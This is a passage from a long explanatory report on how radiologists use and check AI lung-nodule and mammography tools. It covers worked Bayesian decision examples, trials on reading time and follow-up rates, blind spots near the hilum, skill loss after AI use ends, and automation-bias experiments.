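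The breast radiologists also read each case before seeing their tool's output, which placed small shapes on the mammogram where it had classified tissue as malignant. The tool's marks usually differed from their readings as well, mostly because it marked extra areas. They glanced at these and dismissed them. One described "blowing off" many marks on normal scars and unchanged calcium deposits. They also gave little weight to a missing mark, and would not cancel a biopsy of an area that worried them just because the tool had not marked it.

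The third department assessed bone age, an estimate of how mature a child's skeleton is, from an X-ray of the hand. Its tool entered an age directly into the draft report, and in about two-thirds of cases this differed from the radiologist's estimate. The radiologists tried to understand the difference. One had judged a boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9 years, while the tool's estimate was between 9 and 10. She rechecked the X-ray and the reference images in the textbook, found nothing new and kept her original estimate.

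Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the contrast. The chest radiologists felt that their tool reduced their uncertainty, they had richer images for checking its marks, and they were under less time pressure than the breast department. Differences between the tools probably did not cause the contrast, because all three used neural networks, had good published results and did not explain their outputs. The departments also had similar general attitudes to AI.

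The researchers had no data on patient outcomes, so they could not show that the chest radiologists made better decisions. They describe one breast case in which a radiologist recalled a patient because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague later judged the area benign. The tool may have been right, but only long-term follow-up could confirm it. Careful checking can also go wrong. A mistaken AI output can lead radiologists into an error they would have avoided alone, according to Bernstein, a researcher who studies this effect and spoke to AJMC (2026).

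### Why only the chest radiologists investigated

Time pressure may not fully explain what happened in the breast department, where each radiologist read more than 100 cases a day and spent under three minutes on each. Chest radiologists can work almost as fast and still use a tool's alerts. In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues found that specialists in Seoul spent 187 seconds per scan with a nodule tool and reported many more nodules than they did without it. About three minutes is evidently enough for alerts to affect a report, although this does not prove that the radiologists checked every alert properly.

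Lack of time is also a poor explanation for what happened in the bone-age department. Its radiologists were busy, but they took the time to re-examine the X-ray when the tool disagreed with them. They still rarely changed their minds, because they learned nothing new from looking at the same image again.

The difficulty of checking a mark explains more of the difference in the tool's influence between departments. On CT, a few seconds of scrolling can show that a spot is a vessel. A breast radiologist could zoom in, look at other views and consult earlier images, but the marked tissue often looked just like the unmarked tissue beside it. For a hand X-ray, the radiologist had only a single image and a textbook. The tool had the least influence in the departments where a check was least likely to show whether the tool was right.

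Radiologists may skip checks even when each one is quick. The Brisbane consultant who ignored the tool's output found the checks too slow. The Fujifilm tool that Watanabe and colleagues studied at Yamanashi placed about eight marks on each scan, including both correct and incorrect ones. If each mark took five seconds to check, all eight would take about 40 seconds, nearly a quarter of the time the Seoul radiologists spent on a whole scan without AI. A tool that adds one or two marks per scan creates much less work.

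In the Boston audit, the specialists' reports usually differed from the tool's output, and the researchers concluded that many of the specialists probably did not rely on it. But a report can differ because the radiologist checked an alert and rejected it, or because the radiologist never opened the output. The audit data cannot separate these cases, so they do not necessarily contradict the idea that CT makes alerts easy to use.

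How often the marks are useful may matter just as much. A chest radiologist at Urbanside said that almost everyone has nodules, so a tool that looks for them will often be right, even if the ones it finds are harmless. The breast tool was supposed to mark malignant tissue, which is much rarer. After years of unhelpful marks, the breast radiologists may have been right to spend little time on them. Some quick dismissals were also well informed. One radiologist had already seen on earlier images that the marked mass had been there for years. Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure how often either tool was right in daily use, so they cannot tell whether the habit of dismissing marks quickly was sensible or careless.

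There were only three departments, and they differed in their images, workload and diseases, so comparing them cannot isolate a single cause. The ease of checking best explains what the bone-age radiologists did. The breast radiologists most likely acted as they did because they had little time and could expect little benefit from checking each mark.

### When an alert is worth pursuing

The value of pursuing a mark depends on the probability, p, that it is a real nodule, and on the harm or benefit that results. Pursuing a mark that isn't a nodule does some harm, h, such as an unnecessary scan, more radiation, weeks of anxiety or, at worst, a biopsy. Pursuing a real nodule brings a benefit, b, mainly the chance of finding a cancer early.

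If the radiologist pursues the mark, the expected benefit is p·b and the expected harm is (1 − p)·h. It is better to dismiss the mark when the harm is larger:

(1 − p)·h > p·b, or p < h / (h + b).

Before looking at an alert, a radiologist could use the tool's PPV as the starting value of p, the probability that the alert is correct. For Fujifilm's tool at Yamanashi, the PPV was 36.9%. If the marked spot then appears to continue from slice to slice like a vessel, that is strong evidence against a nodule but not proof, because some real nodules look like this too, especially if they touch a vessel.

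A likelihood ratio expresses how strong it is. Assume that 4% of real nodules and 80% of false positives have a vessel-like course. The ratio is 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05. Both percentages are invented, since no study cited here measured them. The calculation multiplies the starting odds by the ratio and converts the result back to a probability:

- starting odds: 0.369 / 0.631 = 0.585
- odds after scrolling: 0.585 × 0.05 = 0.029
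- p after scrolling: 0.029 / 1.029 = 2.8%

For example, out of 1,000 alerts, about 369 are on real nodules, of which about 15 look like vessels. The other 631 are false positives, of which 505 look like vessels. If the radiologist dismisses all 520 vessel-like alerts, about 15 of them, or 2.8%, are real nodules.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm of pursuing a harmless mark (h) and the benefit of pursuing a real nodule (b). If b is 30 times h, the limit is 1/31, or 3.2%. The probability that the mark is a real nodule is below this limit, so the radiologist should dismiss it. If b is 50 times h, the limit drops to 1/51, or 2.0%, and the radiologist should pursue the same mark.

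The starting probability can also change the decision. *External validation of the performance of commercially available deep-learning-based lung nodule detection* tested another commercial tool on low-dose scans from Japanese lung cancer screening. The tool found 96 of 100 nodules but made 396 marks, for a PPV of 24.2%. The last row of the table uses a starting probability of 14%, calculated earlier for Fujifilm's tool in a clinic with one real nodule per scan.

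| Setting | PPV | p for a vessel-like mark | If h:b = 1:30 | If h:b = 1:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm's tool at Yamanashi | 36.9% | 2.8% | Dismiss | Pursue |
| Another tool, Japanese screening scans | 24.2% | 1.6% | Dismiss | Dismiss |
| Fujifilm's tool, one nodule per scan | 14% | 0.8% | Dismiss | Dismiss |

Radiologists do not calculate any of this, and the numbers only illustrate what they weigh by judgement. They rarely know the PPV in their own hospital, and nobody can put exact values on h and b. The steps of the check are also not independent. If a mark looks like a tube both when scrolling and from the side, the two observations are partly the same evidence, so the radiologist should not give both full weight.

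The rule also separates two grounds for dismissal, either of which can justify dismissing an alert. Evidence that the mark is a vessel lowers p. Evidence that a real nodule is tiny or has been stable for years leaves p high but lowers b, because finding it again does the patient little good.

The harm from pursuing a mark also depends on how the radiologist pursues it. Scrolling for a few more seconds does almost no harm, so even an unlikely mark is worth a look. A follow-up CT requires better evidence, and a biopsy requires even more. The same rule might explain some of the behaviour at Urbanside, where a breast radiologist who accepted a wrong mark could send a healthy patient for further tests.

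Doctors can apply the rule to cancers instead of nodules. *AI-assisted nodule detection could boost early lung cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) describes a pilot at six European hospitals in which AI software flagged patients and a clinic tracked their follow-up. The pilot found early lung cancer in 1.6% of the flagged patients, so about 62 had no early cancer for every one who did. Pursuing every flag would break even if the benefit of finding one early cancer were about 62 times the harm of one unnecessary follow-up. The percentage does not show how many of these cancers doctors would have found without the software.

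Researchers use a similar calculation to compare ways of using an AI tool. The usual measure, net benefit, is the number of true positives minus h/b times the number of false positives. AuntMinnie's *How can AI best help in LDCT lung cancer screening?* reports that Meesun Lee and colleagues in Seoul used net benefit to compare three roles for a commercial tool in lung cancer screening. The tool could select the scans that a radiologist would read, assist the radiologist with every scan, or act as a backup that prompts a second look at a possible miss.

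Only the first role had a higher net benefit than reading without AI. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* reports that this role lowered the share of people recalled from 22.1% to 20.8% and the average reading time from 164 to 143 seconds. These results came from a simulation, and in that role nobody would read the scans the tool cleared. Still, they suggest that showing alerts to radiologists does not automatically help patients, even when radiologists can dismiss the alerts.

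### What it costs to accept more alerts

The best evidence on how AI affects reading time comes from the Seoul trial by Hwang and colleagues, published in March 2026. The researchers studied 911 adults without symptoms who had chosen a low-dose chest CT as part of a health check between May and September 2025. They randomly assigned each scan to be read with or without Aview Lung Nodule CAD, a commercial tool from the Korean company Coreline Soft. According to AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time*, the ten chest radiologists had between one and 25 years of experience after their specialist training, and they reported only non-calcified nodules of at least 4 mm.

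| | Without the tool (464 people) | With the tool (447 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per scan | 172 seconds | 187 seconds |
| Any nodule reported | 32.6% | 52.9% |
| Nodule in Lung-RADS category 3 or 4 | 10.3% | 16.9% |
| Follow-up CT recommended | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| Lung cancer diagnosed | 0 | 0 |

Radiologists recommended follow-up about twice as often with the tool, or 79 more times per 1,000 people. The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The published P value is .04, far higher than it would be if every scan counted as independent evidence, probably because the analysis allowed for differences between the ten radiologists, some of whom may recommend follow-up much more readily than others.

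The difference in reading time could easily be due to chance. Some experiments had found large time savings, including one covered by the review *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, in which radiologists took a median of 86 seconds with AI and 160 without. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the tool was not well integrated into the hospital's systems and that radiologists may examine AI marks more carefully when a real patient's treatment depends on them.

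The trial cannot show whether the extra recommendations helped anyone. Half of the participants had been followed for only about seven months, and many follow-up scans for small nodules are not due for six to twelve months. The radiologists also had no reference standard to establish which of the additional nodules were real. The published results do not include the number of alerts they dismissed, so the increase in recommendations could come from wrong alerts they accepted, real nodules they would otherwise have missed, or both.

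Even with longer follow-up, the trial may have been too small to show whether the extra recommendations were worthwhile. Suppose pursuing a nodule is worthwhile when at least one follow-up in 51 finds something important, as in the example with h:b = 1:50. The 79 extra recommendations per 1,000 people would then have to produce about 1.5 important findings, or about 0.7 among the 447 people in the AI group. Even if the tool exactly met that threshold, about half of trials this size would produce no such findings.

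The review of screening software describes three earlier reader studies in which AI assistance raised the share of nodules that readers called actionable. The largest increase was from 53% to 66%. These studies also lacked a reference standard, so nobody knows how many of the additional nodules were malignant.

More detections do not always bring more false positives. Yee's *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT* describes a January 2026 experiment in which AI raised radiologists' sensitivity by 24.3% without a meaningful rise in false positives. Radiologists can evidently filter alerts well under some conditions, but their readings in an experiment don't affect patients, so they may dismiss doubtful marks more readily than they would at work.

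If doctors in the Brazilian screening programme had adopted the software's classification without checking it, the number of positive scans would have almost doubled.

A much larger trial on chest X-rays gives some idea of the scale needed to measure the benefit. AuntMinnie's *AI-based CAD algorithm shows value in 'real-world' setting* reports that radiologists found actionable nodules in 31 of 5,238 people with AI and in 13 of 5,238 without it. Eight people in the AI group had a malignant nodule detected, compared with none in the other group. That is eight more people with malignant nodules among 18 more with actionable ones, a far better ratio than the Seoul trial could demonstrate. But X-rays show fewer small, harmless nodules than CT does, so this ratio is unlikely to hold for CT alerts.

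## How radiologists read the regions where the tool is weak

Most scans show no alert near the hilum, even when the tool is weak there. How much the absence of an alert should reassure a radiologist depends on the tool's sensitivity there and on how likely a lesion was before the tool ran.

### When no alert appears

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, combines the two. Let p be the share of scans with a lesion in the region and S the tool's sensitivity there. If the tool never makes a false mark in the region, the probability that a scan without an alert still contains a lesion is

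p(1 − S) / [p(1 − S) + (1 − p)].

Suppose that 2% of scans have a lesion near the hilum, or 20 in every 1,000. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Sensitivity near the hilum | Lesions marked | Lesions left unmarked | Scans without an alert there | Chance of a lesion on such a scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 982 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 990 | 1.0% |
| 0% (area outside the search region) | 0 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |

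The absence of an alert cuts the risk to a tenth if the tool has 90% sensitivity, but only halves it at 50%. If the tool never searches the area, the absence of an alert gives no information about the risk there. False positives hardly change this. If the tool also wrongly marked 10% of the scans with a clear hilum, the risk without an alert would be 0.23% at 90% sensitivity and 1.1% at 50%.

The patient's symptoms matter more. If a patient is coughing up blood and has a 10% chance of a central lesion before the tool runs, the chance is still about 5% after a tool with 50% sensitivity marks nothing. A radiologist who stopped looking then would miss a lesion in about 1 in 19 such patients.

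### A second look at the hilum, mediastinum and airways

Radiologists who know that a tool is weak in a region can compensate by searching that region again themselves. The British consultant who described Veye's blind spots knew enough to do this, but interviews cannot establish how often radiologists do so.

General advice on reading chest images, with or without AI, is similar. For X-rays, *Could it Be Diagnosed Earlier* recommends spending at least 30 seconds on each image, working systematically, paying particular attention to blind spots and comparing the image with earlier ones.

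On CT, the radiologist can begin with the airways in the lung window, scrolling down the windpipe to where it divides and then following each bronchus outwards. The column of air should continue without a bump or a sudden end. Collapsed lung beyond a bronchus can also suggest that the bronchus is blocked.

The radiologist switches to the soft-tissue window to read the hilum and mediastinum. A rounded structure at the hilum that does not continue as a vessel may be a lymph node or a tumour. Comparing the two sides helps, although the left and right hila normally look slightly different. In the mediastinum, the radiologist checks the thin layers of fat around the windpipe, gullet and great vessels, since a mass may fill or displace these layers.

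Contrast dye makes vessels brighter than most of the tissue around them. *Spectrum of early lung cancer presentation in low-dose screening CT* describes hilar and endobronchial cancers as difficult to recognise on screening scans because these scans are noisier and are done without contrast. A second look is therefore least effective on the scans where NICE allows hospitals to use the software.

Maximum-intensity projection, a common aid to finding nodules, merges several slices into one image by keeping the brightest value at each point. Nodules stand out well against dark lung, but Hendrix and colleagues warn that the method may hide tumours in the smaller bronchi. They add that mucus is common in these bronchi, so radiologists may be less suspicious of what they see there.

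Density can help radiologists tell mucus from a tumour. In the patients that Hendrix and colleagues studied, the median density was 52 HU for primary airway cancers and −38 HU for airway nodules that were not tumours, nearly all of them mucus. But about half of the patients with airway nodules had received contrast dye, which can raise a tumour's density, and some harmless tumours contain fat and are even less dense than mucus. Air inside the nodule suggests mucus. If doubt remains, the patient can have another CT after coughing vigorously, or a bronchoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the airways.

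The Australian screening programme assesses the risk of an airway nodule mainly by its position. According to *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol*, a nodule in a segmental or larger bronchus calls for another scan after three months, and one in a smaller branch after twelve months. Most airway nodules are secretions that clear by themselves, so a radiologist who searches the airways more carefully will also send more people for unnecessary scans.

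### Where radiologists miss cancers themselves

A second look relies on the radiologist finding what the tool missed. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* attributes 7% of radiological errors to blind spots. Those in the chest include the pulmonary artery and the areas around the hilum and the aorta, which overlap with the regions where the tool has trouble.

Airway tumours are a well-known example. Hendrix and colleagues cite a study by White and colleagues of cancers missed on routine CT, in which 10 of 15 were in the bronchi. These tumours averaged 1.2 cm across, and some of the patients had symptoms that strongly suggested an airway tumour, such as coughing up blood. In NELSON, a large European screening trial, 5 of 22 missed cancers began as airway nodules. (*Spectrum of early lung cancer presentation* gives more than a third for the same trial, but the later papers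 agree on 22%.)

Cancers that appear soon after a negative scan show a similar pattern. In *Interval lung cancer after a negative CT screening examination*, Gierada, Pinsky and colleagues reviewed the scans of all 44 people in the National Lung Screening Trial who were diagnosed with lung cancer within a year of a negative CT and before their next one. The reviewers judged 40 of the 44 scans positive in retrospect. The abnormalities included 16 nodules of at least 4 mm, 8 masses in the mediastinum, 6 at the hilum and 6 lesions in the bronchi. Thirty-two of the cancers had reached stage III or IV at diagnosis, and 37 of the patients died of lung cancer.

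These findings show what share of missed cancers were central. To calculate how often radiologists miss central cancers, researchers would also have to count the ones radiologists found. The share also depends heavily on who was studied. In *Etiologies of delayed diagnosis and six‐month outcome of patients*, 81.3% of missed lesions were at the hilum, but the patients had advanced cancer and were already in respiratory failure, which a tumour blocking a large airway can cause.

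Hindsight also makes the misses look more avoidable than they were. Gierada and colleagues mixed in negative scans from 44 people who did not develop lung cancer, and the reviewers also called 17 of those positive. Searching hard enough to find nearly every cancer can evidently produce many false alarms.

A review of lung cancer deaths among people who had been screened suggests how much a better search of the scans could achieve. AuntMinnie's *Lung-RADS review identifies radiologist 'blind spots'* describes the review, a conference abstract by Ashita Tanwar of the University of California, Los Angeles, and colleagues. They identified 91 National Lung Screening Trial participants whose first CT was negative but who died of lung cancer within seven years, and four chest radiologists reread the scans.

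| First scan, on review | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visible nodule that became cancer, Lung-RADS category 3 or 4 | 22 | 24% |
| Visible nodule that became cancer, below those categories | 18 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 51 | 56% |

A more careful reading of the first scan would most clearly have helped the 22 people in the top row. For the next 18, the radiologist could have seen the nodule and still correctly called the scan negative by Lung-RADS. The abstract reports no visible nodule for the other 51, whose cancers may have started later. These figures cover one scan per person, and later scans could have offered more chances to find the cancer.

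Radiologists commonly missed nodules that were against the pleura, alongside bronchi and vessels, or hidden by another abnormality. The abstract does not single out the hilum, and a nodule beside a vessel may be near the hilum or far from it. Software has also missed nodules in some of these positions. In the CT study described earlier, all 14 nodules that the tool missed touched a vessel or the pleura.

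Whether a second look finds such lesions depends on why the radiologist missed them. Hendrix and colleagues cite the argument that readers concentrate on the much more common nodules in the lung tissue and are distracted by major findings elsewhere. A 1.2 cm tumour in a bronchus is usually visible when someone looks directly at it, so another search might well find it, but a radiologist could miss a faint lesion against a vessel as easily the second time as the first.

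The radiologist may also have seen the lesion and judged it harmless. *Guidelines for the management of pulmonary nodules detected by low-dose CT* describes a nodule that a reader took for calcification left by old tuberculosis. Nobody compared it with the earlier scan, and a year later the patient had stage IV small cell cancer. Looking at the same spot again without that comparison would have helped little.

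### When the radiologist and the tool miss the same lesion

Suppose a radiologist misses 15% of central lesions and a tool misses 20%. These rates are invented, but they are close to those of Radiologist A and Fujifilm's tool at Yamanashi. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%. If the tool misses every lesion that the radiologist misses, together they miss 15%, the same as the radiologist alone.

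| Per 100 central lesions | Independent errors | Errors that coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 68 | 80 |
| Found by the radiologist only | 17 | 5 |
| Marked by the tool only | 12 | 0 |
| Missed by both | 3 | 15 |

Any real pairing of a radiologist and a tool probably falls between the two columns. The useful number is the share of the radiologist's misses that the tool also misses, which is 20% in the middle column and 100% in the right-hand one.

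There is evidence that a tool can catch nearly all the cancers that radiologists miss in the lobes of the lung. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Incidence Lung Cancer after a Negative CT Screening*, studied people in the National Lung Screening Trial whose cancer was found at a scheduled scan after an earlier negative one. On the earlier scans, radiologists had missed 74 cancers that were visible and large enough to count as positive by the trial's criteria. A tool from the Korean company Monitor Corporation marked 70 of them, missing only 5%. It averaged 0.16 false positives per scan in people without cancer.

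This result is less useful for the centre of the chest. Of the 60 missed cancers that also met the stricter Lung-RADS criteria, only two were recorded outside the lobes. Many of the cancers that Gierada and colleagues reviewed were masses in the mediastinum or at the hilum, which a nodule detector may not search for. One researcher on the study by Cho and colleagues also worked for Monitor.

Human and software errors overlapped much more on chest X-rays. In *AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays* (2022), Ohlmann-Knafo, Ramanauskas and colleagues asked eight radiologists and trainees in Germany and Lithuania to read 247 images. Software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit then checked for nodules they had overlooked. The readers missed 53 nodules each on average, and the software flagged 42% of these and missed the rest.

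The overlap between the readers' misses and the software's was greatest for the hardest nodules. An earlier panel had sorted the nodules into five levels of difficulty. The published sensitivities imply that the software caught 57% of the readers' misses at the second-hardest level but only 27% at the hardest. The study does not give results for the hilum, where overlapping structures could also lead readers and software to miss the same nodules.

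A second look is more valuable when the radiologist and the tool tend to miss the same lesions, as long as those lesions are visible. With 20 central lesions per 1,000 scans, the radiologist and tool in the example jointly miss 0.6 lesions if their errors are independent and 3 if their errors coincide. If a second look takes 20 seconds per scan and finds half of the remaining lesions, it takes about 5.6 hours per 1,000 scans. It finds 0.3 more lesions in the first case, or one per 19 hours or so, and 1.5 more in the second, or one in under four hours. But when both miss a lesion, it is often because the lesion is hard to see, and a second look might then find far fewer than half.

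### Does knowing about a blind spot help?

Gierada and colleagues conclude that awareness of missed abnormalities may help radiologists identify cancer. This is reasonable, but they did not test it. None of the studies cited here measured whether radiologists find more lesions in a region after learning that they, or their tool, are weak there.

Such an experiment is difficult to design. Hendrix and colleagues decided against comparing their airway detector with radiologists, partly because airway nodules are rare. If half of the scans in a test contain one, the readers soon notice and search the airways harder than they would at work. Even readers who were not supposed to know about the blind spot then learn about it during the test.

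Keeping the lesions rare requires a very large study. Suppose that researchers want to detect a rise in sensitivity from 80% to 90%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success. They need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.1² = 196 central lesions in each group.

If 2% of scans contain one central lesion, each group has to read about 9,800 scans. The researchers would also have to count misses in the rest of the lung, because radiologists who spend more time on the hilum might spend less on other regions.

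### Why it helps to read the scan first

A radiologist who reads the scan before opening the tool's output has already searched the hilum by the time they see that the tool raised no alert there. In concurrent reading, the lack of an alert might discourage that search.

In the example with independent errors, the tool leaves 20 of 100 central lesions unmarked. A radiologist who reads first finds 17 of them. If seeing no alert lowered that detection rate from 85% to 60%, the radiologist would find only 12, and the number missed by both would rise from 3 to 8.

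The same loss of attention does much less harm where the tool is strong. If the tool missed only 5% of lesions in the outer lung, the loss of attention would make radiologists miss between one and two more lesions per 100. An average over the whole lung could therefore hide a serious effect near the hilum. This is a reason for caution about the favourable studies of concurrent reading that Gleeson, Revel and colleagues cite.

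Reading the scan before looking at the tool's output adds at least the time needed to check the output afterwards. If that takes 30 seconds per scan, a radiologist who reads 50 CTs a day works 25 minutes longer. But concurrent reading does not always save this time. In the Seoul trial, radiologists with the tool were no faster than those without it.

Software can reduce the extra work by showing only the marks that differ from the radiologist's. In *Beyond the First Read*, Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues (2025) built a chest X-ray system that displays one of its boxes only if it overlaps none of the radiologist's boxes. To simulate missed findings, they randomly deleted one radiologist annotation from about 30% of the abnormal images. The system found 78% of the deleted findings, and 44% of its suggestions were correct.

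The real figures would probably be worse, because the test leaves out the tendency of people and software to miss the same difficult lesions. Radiologists had noticed all the deleted findings, and deleting them at random makes the simulated reader as likely to miss an obvious lesion as a faint one.

A late check can also introduce errors. Ohlmann-Knafo and colleagues calculated that flagging possible misses after the first reading would raise average sensitivity from 66% to 80% but lower specificity, the share of normal X-rays correctly called normal, from 76% to 66%. If a second radiologist filtered the flags first, sensitivity would be 78% and specificity 73%. The calculation assumes that readers correct every miss the software flags. Some would still decide there was no nodule, so the real gain in sensitivity is likely to be smaller. Several of the researchers worked for Oxipit.

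Reading the scan before seeing the tool's alerts protects radiologists only if they still search properly. A radiologist who expects the tool to catch what they miss may rush the first reading, and after several years may be less practised at searching without it.

### Searching without the tool after two years of use

The most direct evidence on long-term use comes from a Chinese study, *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025). It used 980 chest CTs that three senior general radiologists had reported before their hospital introduced AI. After about 26 months of routine use, the radiologists stopped using the tool and each reread their own old scans, then read them again after three months without AI. They had no AI assistance in any of the three readings.

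| Reading | Scans with at least one nodule reported | Share of 980 | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original report, before AI | 370 | 37.8% | 1 (comparison) |
| Just after stopping AI | 260 | 26.5% | 0.60 (0.53–0.67) |
| After three months without AI | 423 | 43.2% | 1.25 (1.12–1.40) |

Nodules of 5 mm or less accounted for most of the drop. Wu and colleagues suggest there may be a period of vulnerability when a tool is unavailable, followed by recovery. The drop is too large to be due to chance, and it fits the idea that radiologists had come to rely on the software to find small nodules.

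But the conditions also changed. The original readings were real reports on patients, while for the rereadings the radiologists had only the images and nothing depended on the result. They may have left out tiny nodules they saw but considered unimportant. The study had no reference standard, so it cannot show whether the drop of 110 scans reflects missed nodules or fewer unnecessary reports.

The last two readings are easier to compare because the radiologists used only the images both times. They reported nodules on 163 more scans in the final reading. Three months of practice without AI could explain this, but so could memory of the scans or more careful work in the later session. The final rate was also higher than the original one, so a return to old habits alone would not explain it. A comparison group of radiologists who had never used AI and who reread their own scans on the same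 schedule would have helped separate these explanations.

The measure is too coarse to reveal a blind spot. A scan counted as positive if the radiologist reported any nodule, even if they missed a lesion at the hilum and reported only a small nodule elsewhere.

A much larger study in Beijing followed hospitals for longer but never removed the AI tool. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography*, sampled reports on 12,889 patients at two hospitals from April 2018 to March 2022. Anzhen Hospital introduced its tool in January 2019 and Tsinghua Changgung Hospital in June 2021. At both, a junior radiologist drafted each report and a senior one corrected it, and the researchers used the corrected version as the reference standard.

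| | Anzhen, before AI | Anzhen, with AI | Changgung, before AI | Changgung, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,606 | 4,844 | 4,830 | 1,609 |
| Patients with a nodule reported | 39.3% | 55.2% | 46.2% | 53.5% |
| False negative rate of juniors | 8.4% | 5.2% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| False positive rate of juniors | 2.4% | 9.8% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Reports with nodule findings corrected | 4.7% | 7.2% | 6.7% | 7.8% |

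At Anzhen, juniors missed fewer nodules with the tool but wrongly reported many more. At Changgung, neither error rate changed much. The share of reports in which seniors corrected other lung findings, such as patchy shadows, stayed about the same at both hospitals. The results at Anzhen are therefore less likely to be due to a general change in how strictly seniors corrected reports.

Over three years with AI at Anzhen, the juniors' false negative rate fell from 7.1% to 4.4% and then 4.1%. Their false positive rate rose from 7.4% to 13.3% before falling to 8.6%. Even if long use weakened their own search, they did not miss more of the nodules their seniors reported.

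However, the seniors could also see the tool's output, and the study could not detect lesions that both they and the juniors missed. Growing reliance on the tool could therefore even lower the measured false negative rate, because juniors and seniors would increasingly agree on whatever the tool had marked.

At Changgung, emergency patients also rose from 18% to 43% of the sample after the tool arrived, and patients aged 55 or over fell from 63% to 44%. The software at Anzhen moved to another company's platform in 2021, and the earlier period there covered only nine months. Liu and colleagues never had the juniors read without AI once the tool was in use, so their figures measure the radiologist and the software together and cannot show how well either hospital's radiologists would search the hilum without the tool.

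## What wrong output does to radiologists' decisions

Users of nodule software say they ignore its false marks and search harder where it is weak. To measure how well they do this, researchers can show radiologists a wrong AI result for images with a known diagnosis and count how many follow it.

Automation bias is following a wrong AI result despite evidence that one would otherwise have heeded. Its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Radiologists can also make the opposite error and reject a correct result. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) calls the mistrust behind this error "algorithmic aversion".

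### Planted errors on chest X-rays

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times between September 2020 and January 2022. Half of the X-rays showed biopsy-confirmed lung cancer, and the other half came from people whose CT showed no nodule or mass. For each X-ray, the radiologists decided whether to recommend a follow-up CT.

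The radiologists read without AI in the first session. In each of the other three, they believed they were testing a new AI program, but no program existed. Atalay, a chest radiologist, had labeled every image "normal" or "abnormal". The label appeared in the corner of the image, and the experimenter also read it aloud. Atalay deliberately labeled four of the 45 cancers "normal" and eight of the 45 clear X-rays "abnormal", which gave the imaginary tool a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 82%.

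In one session, the experimenter said that the AI results would not be saved. In the other two, the experimenter said they would be. In one of those two, a box also surrounded the suspicious area whenever the label was "abnormal". The table covers only the 12 images with wrong labels and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Session | Cancers labelled "normal": no CT recommended | Clear X-rays labelled "abnormal": CT recommended |
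|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) |

Wrong labels led the radiologists to miss cancers they had found on their own and to recommend more unnecessary scans. Correct labels made them more accurate.

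The experiment was small. The researchers excluded one of the six radiologists, who suspected its real purpose. The other five together made only 20 readings of the four mislabelled cancers in each session, so a 33% miss rate means six or seven misses. All six also co-wrote the paper, although they learned of the deception only afterwards. The effect sizes are therefore uncertain, but missed cancers rose significantly in all three sessions with AI.

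Automation bias may not explain all of the extra false positives. The radiologists had already recommended a CT for about half of these clear X-rays, so the images were evidently hard to judge. An "abnormal" label was right 41 times out of 49 (84%), so an undecided radiologist would have had good reason to follow the label.

The missed cancers are harder to defend. Suppose a radiologist is 95% sure that an X-ray shows cancer, or odds of 19 to 1. A "normal" label appeared on 4 of the 45 cancers and 37 of the 45 clear images, so it should multiply the odds by 4/37. That leaves odds of about 2 to 1, or a 67% chance of cancer, which is easily enough to justify a CT. The 95% is invented, but the radiologists must have had fairly clear evidence, since they found nearly all of these cancers without AI.

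### What the box and the saved result changed

Without a box, the radiologists recommended a CT for 86.0% of the clear X-rays that the AI had mislabelled when they thought its result would be kept, and for 80.5% when they thought it would be deleted. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about two of the 40 readings. The corresponding difference in missed cancers could be due to chance.

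Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with a saved AI result feels legally safer. The English radiographers who went along with doubtful alerts because they remained responsible for their reports may have reasoned the same way. Hospitals that use Veye save its output with the scan. The effect could be stronger in practice, because readers in the experiment knew no patient would sue them.

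The effect of the box is harder to explain. In the session with boxes, the share of cancers that radiologists missed fell from 33.0% to 20.7%, but boxes appeared only on images labelled "abnormal", so the four cancers that the AI missed had none. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images and left radiologists more attention for these four. However, the session with boxes always came last. By then the radiologists had seen every image three times and might have learned to distrust the labels, even though the sessions were almost four months apart on average.

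The session with boxes most resembles nodule software, which always marks a location. Even in that session, the radiologists missed about one in five of the cancers that were wrongly labeled "normal".

### A more accurate AI and a less accurate one

*Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether readers can tell a good AI tool from a poor one. In this experiment at Seoul National University, 20 chest radiologists and 10 trainees read 120 X-rays, 60 of which showed lung cancer. They first read the X-rays without AI, and the researchers then split the readers into two groups with equal scores. Each group read the X-rays again with one of two AI models, without knowing that there were two. The researchers had trained the weaker model on only 10% of the data, according to *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection*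 (2023), a release from the Radiological Society of North America.

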